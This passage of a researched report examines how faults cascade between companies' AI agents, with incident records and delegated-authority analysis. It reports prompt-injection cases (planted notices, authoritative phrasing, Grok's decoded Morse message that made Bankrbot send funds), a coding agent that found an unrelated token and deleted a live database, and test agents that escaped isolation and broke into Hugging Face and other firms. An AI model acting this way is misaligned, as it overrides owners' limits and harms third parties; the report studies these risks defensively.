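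A fault can reach most of a short chain of agents even when the threshold condition predicts no sustained growth. The one-way chain has a spectral radius of zero, so it falls below the threshold, and each agent has one reader, so R is at most 1. The codeword still reached 92% of the agents, because a fault that passes nine times out of ten will usually get to the end of a short chain. A fault that would never spread widely in a market could therefore do serious damage in a supply chain of five companies.

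These estimates are rough. The researchers fitted two parameters to four points per shape, so a close fit is weak evidence that the model is right. The spread of a meaningless codeword also measures copying rather than belief.

In a more realistic test, the researchers put an outdated notice that a data source had moved into the first agent's instructions. They tested teams of three or four agents built with six popular software frameworks. In five frameworks every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth 89% did on average. Some teams included an agent to review the others' work, but this did not reliably stop the error.

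How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. Xie and colleagues tested two frameworks with a manager agent at the centre. An error planted in the manager reached the whole team, but when they planted it in a worker, the infection rate was 16% in one framework and 10% in the other. A marketplace operator or payment provider has a similarly central position among companies, although it may pass on much less of what it receives than a manager agent does.

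Wording also mattered. Plain false claims that the researchers inserted into the agents' messages rarely reached the finished work, but claims with added phrases such as "per company policy" reached it in 85% to 100% of tasks in five of the six frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in the sixth. An attacker therefore has partial control over p. A company that has tested its agents only with crude false claims may have measured an R well below 1 that doesn't apply to the claims a competent attacker would send.

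### Cutting the rate at which errors pass

Xie and colleagues also tested a defence. Software between the agents split each message into single claims, compared them with claims it had already confirmed, and sent contradictory ones back for correction. On the least resource-intensive setting, β in one hub-shaped team fell from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of affected agents at the end fell from 80% to 18%.

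Blocking errors was essential. Across the tasks in one comparison, the defence kept the error out of only 3% of finished results when it could detect errors but not block them, compared with 2% when there was no defence.

The fitted δ for the defended teams was zero, which in the researchers' equation means the error was still growing, only slowly. The runs ended before it grew much. Slower growth could give an organisation with people on call enough time to respond, but among agents that deal with each other around the clock, it might only delay the same result.

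This defence is difficult in practice to use between companies, because the software reads every message in the team and keeps one record of confirmed claims. The kettle manufacturer could install it in front of its own sales agent, but would need a shared framework to cover the retailer and the carrier too.

### Errors that shrink along the way

Errors do not always grow as agents pass work along. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three agents that answered questions on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The researchers broke the answers into single claims and scored how poorly reference facts supported them, partly by using a language model as a judge. In the three-agent chains, this error score fell from 0.42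 after the first agent to 0.27 after the third. (The score runs from 0 to 1, but it is not the percentage of false claims.)

The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected 35% and weakened another 19%. Errors survived unchanged in 21% of cases and got worse in only 7%. Correction had a downside, as agents deleted 11% of claims and spoiled or needlessly removed a further 4% that had been right. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

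Part of the improvement probably comes from the choice of models. In the main runs, each model's average score is identical to the average for one position, which suggests that GPT-5.3 always wrote first and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct third. LLaMA may make fewer unsupported claims. However, the researchers also tried the three models in all six orders. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote first and about 0.33 when it wrote last, so later agents seem to correct some errors whichever model they run on.

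The two studies tested different kinds of error. Jamshidi and colleagues asked general-knowledge questions, so a later agent could recognise a mistake about photosynthesis from its model's training. They did not test planted instructions or other attacks. The notice about the data source in *From Spark to Fire* concerned a fact internal to the project, so agents could not have used general knowledge to identify the error. Most of what companies tell each other is also internal information. For example, the manufacturer's sales agent cannot work out how many kettles the retailer has in stock from general knowledge about kettles.

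### What applies to separate companies

In both studies the agents cooperated on one task, so the measured rates may not hold for companies that bargain with each other. Those companies have reasons to distrust each other's claims, which should lower p. But the Salesforce-led study found that agents acting for separate principals rarely checked claims either, so the difference may be small unless companies build in checks.

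Companies also see less of each other's work. The agents in *Hallucination Cascade* could read the original question and every earlier answer, but the manufacturer receives only an order and can't see the stock reading that caused it. Errors that a cooperating team would catch could therefore last longer between companies, even if fewer of them get in.

The effects of network shape seem more likely to carry over, because they depend less on the agents' goals. A false report is harder to resist when it arrives from several partners, and a fault can spread further from a company with many partners. Neither study used more than a handful of agents in its main experiments, so it is unclear how large these effects would be among hundreds of companies.

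### The same mistake in many places

R does not describe a common-cause failure, such as a bad update to a model that many companies share. If 300 companies use the model, the update affects all 300 at once, however many partners each has.

Using different models may offer less protection than their different names suggest. Reid and colleagues cite research by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. How notable that is depends on how many wrong answers were available. If each question had three, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time.

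Shared models can also make a true cascade worse. In the illustrative case of k = 5 and p = 0.4, 31 organisations are affected on average after four hops, assuming that each company responds independently. If all companies instead use one model that always accepts the same 40% of faults and always rejects the rest, an accepted fault has an R of 5 and reaches 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 organisations in two minutes, while a rejected fault affects only the first. The average rises about tenfold, to about 313, although a company picked at random still adopts 40% of new faults.

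Such a market would also look safer than it is, because most faults would stop immediately and few medium-sized incidents would come before a large one as a warning. Real models are less consistent than this, and companies give them different instructions and tools, so the true effect should lie between the two extremes.

### Agents that react to a price they are moving

Agents can also disrupt each other through a market without passing on a fault or making a mistake. Reid and colleagues give the example of consumers' agents that shop for insurance or energy among a few sellers. One seller lowers its price slightly, and many agents switch to it at once. The surge in demand leads it to raise its price. The agents then all move to whichever seller is now cheapest, which raises its price in turn, and the cycle repeats.

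In a hypothetical market, three electricity retailers charge $100 a month until one drops its price to $98. Thousands of agents switch to it overnight. The retailer has to buy extra power at short notice and raises its price to $106, so the agents leave for a competitor at $100, which soon has the same problem. Checking claims more carefully would not help, because every price the agents read is accurate and every agent is following its instructions to find the cheapest plan.

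Cutting the connection between any two agents would not help either, because the agents never exchanged a message. Each one reacted to the price, and their combined reactions moved it. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) models a comparable indirect link between investment funds that hold the same assets.

The price swings grow if each change causes enough switching to set off a larger one, as when a $2 cut led to an $8 rise in the electricity example. They fade if each change is smaller than the one before, much as a fault dies out when R is below 1. Agents would cause smaller changes if they checked prices on different days or switched only for a substantial saving.

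The agents in this example are hypothetical, but similar loops have occurred in financial markets, where algorithmic trading contributed to the 2010 Flash Crash. Reid and colleagues think language-model agents could bring the speed of algorithmic trading to ordinary markets as more buyers and sellers adopt them. That would require many consumers to let agents switch providers without asking them, and sellers to adjust prices quickly in response.

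### When more links make companies safer

Companies aren't always safest with as few partners as possible, even though every additional partner raises R in the branching model. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) shows why, using a model of banks that have lent money to each other. Each bank must pay outside creditors, such as depositors and employees, before it repays other banks. A bank whose investments do badly may have to sell them early at a loss. If it still can't pay its debts, the banks that lent to it lose money, and some of them may default too.

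"Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks" compares networks in which every bank owes and is owed the same total, so only the pattern of lending differs. When losses are small, the safest pattern is the one in which every bank borrows equally from all the others, and the most fragile is a ring, in which each bank borrows from only one other. When losses exceed a certain size, the network in which every bank borrows from all the others also becomes fragile, and banks are much safer in groups that lend little to each other.

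In a simplified example, one of five banks fails, and each of the other four can absorb a loss of $10 million. If the failure costs them $16 million and they share it equally, each loses $4 million and all four survive. If each bank had instead lent only to the next in a ring, one bank would take the whole $16 million and fail, and its own lender would absorb the remaining $6 million. If the failure costs $60 million, sharing it equally costs each bank $15 million, and all four fail. If the failed bank and one other had lent only to each other, that other bank would fail too, but the remaining three would survive, and outside creditors would bear the rest of the loss.

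*Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey of this research, describes the turning point as the point where losses exceed the whole system's spare funds. It also reports a more extreme modelling result, that banks are best off with no links at all if large losses are likely.

Companies with agents face the same trade-off for losses they can divide. A retailer that buys kettles from five manufacturers loses only a fifth of its supply if one of them accepts a false order and runs out of capacity. But a hidden instruction reaches each company in full, however many receive it, as if each bank in the example had to bear the full $16 million. Having more partners can therefore protect a retailer from a shortage while exposing it to more compromised documents.

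An agent with more partners has more chances to hear a false claim, but also more chances to hear a true one that contradicts it. The equation in *From Spark to Fire* leaves out this benefit, because an affected neighbour raises an agent's chance of adopting the error but an unaffected neighbour does not lower it. In practice, the benefit depends on whether the partners have independent sources and whether anyone acts on the contradiction.

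The two approaches also identify the most dangerous organisation differently. Xie and colleagues look for the agent with the highest eigenvector centrality, a standard measure that counts an agent as important if it is connected to other important agents. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that this measure can pick out the wrong bank when defaults spread through debt, and propose measuring instead how exposed each bank is to distress at another. A marketplace operator that wants to know which member could do the most harm would therefore need to rank members separately for malicious instructions and unpaid invoices.

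Losses may spread differently through supply chains than through banks. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on industries that supply each other, where losses pass along in proportion rather than through sudden defaults. In those models, large downturns depend on how unequally the links are distributed, not on how many there are overall. A market in which everyone relies on the same carrier could therefore be fragile even if most companies have only a few partners.

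## What recorded incidents show so far

In 2026, several failures involving AI agents spread beyond the organisation where they began. But late in the year there still seemed to be no published case like the kettle chain, in which agents of different companies trade with each other and one company's error disrupts a third company. We can judge how close each incident came by asking whether the failure crossed from one organisation to another, whether agents were acting on both sides, and whether the failure then reached a third party.

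| Incident | What happened | Crossed between organisations? | Agents on both sides? | Passed on to a third party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A software company's coding agent deleted its database at a cloud provider | Yes | No | Yes, car rental businesses lost their bookings |
| Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | One company's chatbot wrote a post that made another company's bot send money | Yes | Yes, but an outsider set it off | No further organisation is known to have failed |
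| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems | Yes | No, although the victim used AI to defend itself | The agents used other services too, but no onward failure is known |
| Anthropic's disclosure, July 2026 | Claude models entered the systems of other organisations | Yes | No sign of it | Unclear |
| Indian contractor, disclosed October 2026 | An agent working with one company's data reached that company's contractor | Yes | No sign of it | It reached a business partner, but no onward failure is known |
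| Outages of November 2026 | A bank, an aviation regulator and a software company had failures close together | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |

### PocketOS and the car rental businesses

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud provider. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane, the company's founder, describes what the agent did next.

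The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit in which Railway stores a customer's data. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a deletion request. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

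Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. The volume's backups seemed to be gone too, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy.

On Saturday morning, people came to collect their cars and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Every booking made in the previous three months was missing. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment histories at the payment company Stripe. Some of PocketOS's newer clients were missing from the restored database, although Stripe was still billing them.

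The data came back a few days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's message of 27 April announcing the recovery. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms that PocketOS got all its data back. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen. Railway keeps separate backups at another site in case of disasters such as a data-centre fire, but he does not say which copy it used for the recovery.

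Railway already gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same request directly to Railway's API, the deletion was immediate. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes, and it now delays deleting the backups as well. Crane noticed the problem within minutes, so with this delay in place he could have reversed the deletion on Friday afternoon, and the rental businesses would probably have opened on Saturday with their bookings intact. A delay like this doesn't require anyone to predict what an agent will do, but somebody still has to notice the mistake in time, which is easy when a database is missing and harder when a few records have been altered.

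Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about some of the causes. Crane writes that every Railway token had full permissions, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but Railway's steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Both had interests to protect, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was defending its product. But they agree on the events that matter most here. The agent found a token nobody had given it for the job, and Railway's system carried out its request immediately.

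In the written "confession" that Crane quotes at length, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system. This is weaker evidence, because a language model writes such an explanation afterwards, in reply to a question, and the explanation may not match what caused the action.

The failure started at PocketOS, went through Railway's interface and came back to PocketOS, which then could not serve the rental businesses. Railway's own operations continued, so it seems better to treat Railway as the route by which PocketOS damaged itself than as a company that failed. If this is a cascade, it has one clear hop, from PocketOS to its clients. Counting Railway as a separate hop would suggest that it had adopted an error the way the kettle manufacturer adopted a false order.

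The rental businesses had no chance to check anything. If a business's bookings exist only in a supplier's database, it loses them when the supplier does, however careful it is. Partial records held by others helped in this case. Stripe had records of who had paid, and customers had their confirmation emails.

To the rental businesses, the weekend looked like any other serious failure at a software supplier. A tired engineer with the same token could have caused it. The agent's part came at the start, when it met a small obstacle in a test system and looked for a way round it. Abdelwahab argues that a person who realises they have made a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going.

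### A payment bot that obeyed a chatbot

The closest known case to a transaction between two companies' agents involved cryptocurrency. Grok, a chatbot from the AI company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X. Bankrbot, which belongs to a separate business, Bankr, reads posts there and can move money in response. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for any X account that interacts with its platform, so Grok's account had one.

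In early May 2026, somebody sent Grok a message in Morse code. Grok decoded it and posted the result, an instruction for Bankrbot to send 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB to another wallet. Bankrbot treated the post as a command and sent them. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) puts the value at roughly $155,000 to $200,000. The original message had been deleted, so CryptoSlate pieced the sequence together from posts on X and the public record of the transfer. The details of what Grok was asked are therefore less certain than the payment.

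This incident followed the hidden-instruction route from the earlier experiments, but with real money. Grok answered a puzzle and Bankrbot carried out the answer as a payment command, which is normal behaviour for a chatbot and a payment bot. The failure came from the connection between them, because Bankrbot treated Grok's words as authority to spend from Grok's wallet. The case shows that one company's agent can trigger a payment by another's. It is weaker evidence about whether ordinary trading errors spread the same way, since an outsider caused the transfer on purpose and neither bot was negotiating or buying anything.

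Giskard (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI, reports that the recipient sold the tokens immediately, which briefly affected the price. Other DRB holders could have lost money as a result, but there is no report of another organisation failing. Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that the rest was a matter for discussion with the DRB community.

Bankrbot's developers had already cut off Grok's access in March 2025, after Grok used the bot to create 17 cryptocurrencies, one of which reached a market value of $30 million, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025). CryptoSlate reports that an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok to stop one language model from passing instructions to another. The developers left this block out when they rewrote the agent, and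 have since added a stronger one.

The mistake was ordinary and seems likely to recur elsewhere. A company that blocks a risky counterparty in its software has to remember to restore the block every time it replaces that software. Neither Grok nor its owner had any reason to notice that the block was gone.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The best-documented incident between two organisations began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. Agents in the test got out of their isolated environment and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test and did not know who the intruder was.

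Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI tools that sort through security alerts. It contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company did not know which model was behind it. It also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, so people who might have been affected got a warning before anyone had identified the source.

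*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. On 16 July, after reading news of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI contacted the company to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI too. Three days later, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own systems, and it found that its agents had obtained Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the intruder had used them. OpenAI then realised that its own agents were the intruder and said so publicly on 21 July.

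Hugging Face was the first to notice and disclose the intrusion. The two companies linked it to OpenAI's agents when they talked, because Hugging Face knew which credentials the intruder had used and OpenAI knew which credentials its agents had found.

Part of the delay arose inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that a team there saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what this meant, and the tests resumed. Apparently, a company can have the information it needs to identify itself as the source of a problem and still take weeks to realise it.

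In a 28 July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, two of them only to read data, and that it was informing the services' owners. The agents also entered an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and used it as a base for later attacks. That comes fairly close to a chain, because a weakness at one organisation helped the agents reach another.

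But the same agents, all running at OpenAI, carried out every step. Shutting them down would have stopped the activity everywhere. In the kettle example, by contrast, switching off the retailer's agent would leave the manufacturer's trucks booked and the carrier's other customer waiting. The Hugging Face incident is therefore better described as one organisation's agents reaching several others than as a failure that those others passed along.

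The incident could have become a cascade because many organisations download models and data from Hugging Face, which makes it as well connected as the payment provider in the branching model. If the agents had altered a popular model, the fault could have reached people who had no involvement in the test. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models, datasets or applications, and it checked that the software it distributes was clean.

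### More agents outside their tests

After OpenAI's announcement, other developers reported similar events. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that one had gone undetected for months. On 5 August, Meta said that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had breached an outside company's systems during a security test.

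These cases are weak evidence about commercial agents. The developers were testing what their models could do, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and several of the tests involved hacking tasks. A purchasing agent would normally have no reason to break into anything. The incidents do show that a failure at one organisation can involve a second organisation that never agreed to deal with the first.

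In a later case, an agent doing research with information from an American company ended up in the systems of an IT services firm in Noida, near Delhi, that had done work for that company. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* attributes this account to a senior government official, who said the models in the Indian cases came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither developer had commented when the newspaper published its story.

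The path in the Noida case resembles the one from the retailer to the carrier, two companies that may have no agreement with each other and are connected only through a partner. But the report does not describe a failure at the American company or any resulting change in what the contractor did. The agent seems to have followed the connection between the companies, but no faulty order or message passed between them.

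In an advisory of 15 October, India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, said that none of the affected Indian organisations had noticed the access. In every case, the AI developers had discovered it while reviewing their own records. Hugging Face, a technology company, had automated detection and staff on call, but the Indian cases suggest that many organisations would have to wait for the developer to tell them.

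### How long organisations waited to hear

Several of these disclosures came long after the incident. The intervals in the table are not strictly comparable, because some end when the affected organisation learned of the incident and others end with a public statement.

| Incident | Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Intrusion begins, 11 July | OpenAI identifies its own agents, 20 July | 9 days |
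| Medicare portal | Access, 18 June | Notice to the government, 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Various dates | Public disclosure, 30 July | Months in at least one case |
| Google | Events in May | Google's confirmation in September | 3 to 5 months |

In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took eight days to detect suspicious activity and another day to connect it with the break-in. Hugging Face had OpenAI's confirmation roughly ten days after the break-in, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Most of the delay came from OpenAI not knowing what its agents were doing, so a rule requiring it to report within a day of discovery would have shortened the wait very little.

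The dates for the other cases don't allow the same breakdown. Twelve weeks passed between the access to the portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, and the notice to the government. If the developer found out in June, it took a long time to report the access, but if it found out in September, it reported promptly and had been monitoring its agents poorly. Google's case is further complicated because a company may tell those affected privately well before it confirms anything in public. In at least one of Anthropic's cases, slow detection explains much of the delay.

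Nine days is short for a security investigation, but a fault could spread widely between trading partners in that time. In the slower branching example, with an R of 2 and one hop per working day, a fault would make six hops between Saturday 11 July and Monday 20 July and reach an average of 127 organisations, including the first. None of the recorded intrusions spread like this. The figure only shows how far a fault could spread in the time OpenAI took to recognise its own agents, even with a security team and a public description of the attack to help it.

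PocketOS is the exception. Crane knew within minutes what had happened and whose agent was responsible, because a destroyed database is easy to notice and PocketOS both ran the agent and suffered the loss. When one company runs the agent and another suffers the harm, both may fail to recognise the incident from what each can see.

### Outages that looked like a cascade

In November 2026, Americans had trouble with bank accounts, flights and email in quick succession. The organisations affected included JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and Microsoft. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, went on television and repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. But he also called the incidents unrelated and said he was 98% certain they were not cyberattacks.

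*Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports more ordinary explanations so far: the FAA's disruption was linked to a router installation, the bank's to a software bug and Microsoft's to a shortage of network capacity. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) also concludes that the outages were probably unconnected, so on this evidence they were not a cascade.

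AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the outages. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that security teams are rushing to fix flaws that AI systems have discovered, and that some of the fixes have themselves caused failures. If this explains several of the outages, their common cause was the pressure to install fixes quickly.

### Why an empty record proves little

Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that even deliberate coordination between agents inside one organisation was rare. There have probably been few opportunities for an ordinary order or quote to go wrong between two companies' agents and then disrupt a third, so a lack of recorded cascades offers little reassurance.

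The absence of known cascades doesn't put a useful limit on the risk, because nobody has published how many faults pass between agents of different companies or what share of cascades gets reported. Suppose there had been 1,000 such faults, and none was known to have become a cascade. If every cascade came to light, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of faults turn into one. If only one cascade in ten were recognised and published, that limit would rise to about 3%. With 50 faults and the same reporting, the rate could be above 50% and we might still have seen no cascades.

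The share is probably low, because each company in a transaction sees only its own part of it. Fortune (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to find a shirt without buying it, and buys it anyway. The companies' records show the charge but don't connect it to the task the customer set. If the ten kettle orders had been real, the manufacturer might have recorded that a customer changed its mind, and the carrier might have recorded a busy week. The pharmacy wholesaler whose load stayed in the yard would have complained about a late truck.

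Companies also have little reason to publicise such incidents. A retailer and a manufacturer that want to keep trading would probably settle the cost of some unwanted kettles between themselves, and most duties to report incidents cover other kinds of harm. The PocketOS case became public because an angry founder wrote about it. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point says many more such incidents are happening quietly. He may well be right, but he gives no count, and his company sells protection against them.

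Public incident collections do little to fill the gap because they rely largely on press coverage. The AI Incident Database's entry on Grok and Bankrbot cites a news site and Giskard's post among its sources. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) covers the same case in a summary labelled as AI-generated. Several entries about one event can therefore look like independent confirmation when they repeat the same few accounts.

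The cases that reach the public are therefore an unrepresentative sample. They include a dramatic deletion, a theft that anyone could watch on a public ledger, and break-ins by agents belonging to AI developers that employ investigators and were under intense scrutiny. A wrong delivery date that cost three companies a few thousand dollars each would be much harder to find, even if such errors were far more common.

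## How delegated authority outlasts the person who granted it

The token that Cursor used to delete PocketOS's database came from an unrelated job, and Railway's system accepted it because it was valid. A valid token shows that somebody once approved something, but not that this person still works for the company, still wants the result or would take responsibility for it. The person with the best reason to withdraw a standing delegation may have left the company.

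### The life of one delegation

In the kettle example, the delegation starts when the retailer's head of buying approves a request on a screen. Many business systems handle this through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one application limited access to another without sharing a password. The retailer's ordering system records her consent and issues two credentials to the purchasing agent. An access token lets the agent place orders and might last an hour. A refresh token lets it get new access tokens and might last for months or have no expiry date.

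When an employee approves an application's access, the system checks that she has logged in and that her role allows the approval, but it can't check whether she understood the request. From mid-2025, callers posing as IT support persuaded employees at several companies to approve an application the callers controlled, according to Microsoft research described in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths Tied to a Year of ShinyHunters* (2026). Real employees had made every login and click, and the application kept its access to customer records after the phone call ended.

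An honest approval also leaves a lot unrecorded. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that people give agents vague instructions, and so hand over considerable authority to decide how a task is done. The head of buying may have told the agent to keep the shops well stocked for Christmas and meant only last Christmas, but the credential contains only a $50,000 limit and a list of suppliers.

An hour later the access token expires. The agent presents its refresh token and the system issues a new access token without involving a person. If this happens every hour, the system renews the agent's authority 8,760 times a year, based on a single approval from the head of buying. Each time, it checks that the refresh token is genuine, unexpired and not cancelled.

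The purchasing agent then starts a helper agent to deal with kettle suppliers, and limits it to $10,000 an order. To save time, the helper gives the manufacturer a separate token that lets the sales agent read the retailer's stock figure and create top-up orders of up to $5,000. The manufacturer stores this token on its own server. The retailer can't inspect that server, and its ordering system will accept ordinary tokens like this one from anyone who presents them.

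*Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes ways to limit such chains. Each delegation can cover fewer actions than the one before it, as in the kettle example, and a company can cap how many times authority is passed on. With a cap of three, authority could pass from the head of buying to the agent, then to the helper, then to the manufacturer, but no further. The paper also warns that chains and their conditions become harder to track once delegates can pass authority to others. The head of buying approved one agent and may never have heard of the helper or the manufacturer's token.

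### When people leave and companies change hands

None of the following events changes the token, so the ordering system goes on accepting it.

| Event | What the software checks | What it does not check |
|---|---|---|
| The head of buying resigns | The agent's token is valid and the order is within its limit | Whether anyone at the retailer still wants the order |
| The retailer ends its contract with the manufacturer | The manufacturer's token is valid | Whether the two companies still do business |
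| A rival of the retailer buys the manufacturer | The same token arrives from the same server | Who now controls the sales agent |
| A sole trader dies | The agent's token and payment card are valid | Whether there is still a business to supply |

When the head of buying resigns, the IT department disables her login. If the agent was running under her account, it may stop placing kettle orders that evening. Companies can avoid this with a service account, a login that belongs to no individual, but then the agent keeps running no matter who leaves. Reid and colleagues advise against running agents on employees' own credentials or on shared ones. They recommend giving each agent its own identity, linked to a named person who oversees its configuration and behaviour, and they think mature standards already make this possible. The link only helps if somebody updates it when that person leaves.

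The end of a contract is easier to miss because the legal department keeps the document with the end date, while the token is in the ordering system and the copy is on the manufacturer's server. A sale of the manufacturer is a different problem. The manufacturer may still make kettles and answer emails as before, but if its new owner competes with the retailer, the owner's staff can now use the token the retailer issued to read the retailer's stock levels.

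A sole trader has no IT department to shut down an agent when its owner dies. Suppose a florist's agent orders roses every Monday and pays by card, and the florist dies on a Saturday. On Monday the agent places its order, the grower cuts the flowers and a courier takes them to a locked shop. The orders may continue until the bank blocks the card or a relative discovers the agent. The law determines whether her estate has to pay for the roses already cut.

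### A limit that changed during a negotiation

Software can also miss a change of mind by someone who is still in charge. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The agent negotiates with suppliers' agents in an online marketplace. Maintenance problems stretch the talks over several days, during which a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000. The manager corrects it in the company's identity and access management system, which records who may do what. But the agent read its limit only at the start, and it closes a deal above $10,000.

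Suppose the talks last four days, the manager corrects the limit on the third day, and the final price is $16,000. On the fourth day, the agent compares that price with the $20,000 limit it read on the first day and goes ahead. The supplier cannot know that anything is wrong. The company's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

A fresh check of the agent's authority just before the deal would have stopped the deal. Reid and colleagues recommend such a check at every privileged action, especially after a delay or a handoff. But by the fourth day, the agent would already have spent a day offering money it was no longer allowed to spend, and the supplier might have turned away another buyer. Reid and colleagues therefore also say that a change in permissions should interrupt a task already running. An interruption on the third day would have let the agent lower its offer or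 withdraw before anyone relied on the higher one.

As with secret price limits, ordinary software should do the checking. The company's payment software could read the current limit before releasing money.

This is still an easy case, because the manager noticed the mistake. If the manager had left the company on the second day without telling anyone, every check on the fourth day would have returned $20,000, and the software would have been correct to approve the purchase.

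### Why companies don't ask a person every time

The agent could instead ask a person before it commits to anything. That would be sensible for one $16,000 purchase, but it takes a lot of staff time when the agent does routine work. If the kettle retailer's agent places 400 orders a day and each takes two minutes to review, review takes more than 13 hours a day. Orders that arise at night wait until morning. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that requiring confirmation for every action can eliminate the value of delegating.

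The reviewers may also stop reading what they approve. Reid and colleagues describe how people who face a stream of approval requests come to trust the software too much and stop forming their own view of the task. They tire and approve by reflex, and over time they can lose the skill to judge the work. This can go on for a long time before anything fails. A retailer in this position has a record of 400 approvals a day but very little supervision. That could be worse than an open standing delegation, because an auditor who saw the record would assume that somebody had checked the requests.

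These effects are familiar from older kinds of automation, but there is less evidence about approving the actions of AI agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* discusses Magentic-UI, a research prototype in which people plan work with agents and approve risky steps. Its developers evaluated it with benchmarks, simulated users, qualitative studies and safety tests. The paper considers these evaluations informative, but notes that they don't show whether such heavy use of approvals stays effective over long periods or with many tasks. So we don't know how quickly a buyer's attention would fade at 40 or 400 orders a day.

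Reid and colleagues suggest letting automatic rules handle cheap, reversible actions and sending a person only those that are expensive, irreversible or unusual. If one order in twenty needs a person, the retailer's reviewer has 20 to read, which takes about 40 minutes. They also suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing the agents down when the queue exceeds it. A company can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors in the queue. If a reviewer catches only three out of ten, the other approvals from that week provide little assurance.

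There is therefore a good case for letting an agent place routine orders on standing authority, as some customers of the procurement start-up Lio apparently came to do. But a company that stops reviewing the orders needs to review the authority itself, and the people who benefit from that authority have little reason to suggest a review.

### A standing delegation that cannot act

In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) propose AgentBound, a design that tries to keep the convenience of standing authority without leaving the agent with a powerful credential. They argue that ordinary authorisation systems assume a person is present when a transaction starts, which is not true of an agent that starts on a schedule.

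AgentBound divides delegated authority into two levels. The owner signs a standing delegation, which contains the agent's identity, its maximum permissions, its schedule and a fixed expiry date. This document can only be used to issue task delegations, short-lived credentials that each cover one cycle of work.

In the kettle example, a cycle might be a day. Each morning the system confirms that the standing delegation is still valid and fetches the latest version of the owner's written rules, which Kaul and colleagues call a constitution. It then issues a credential for that day's orders, with a narrower scope, an expiry time and a cryptographic fingerprint of the rules in force.

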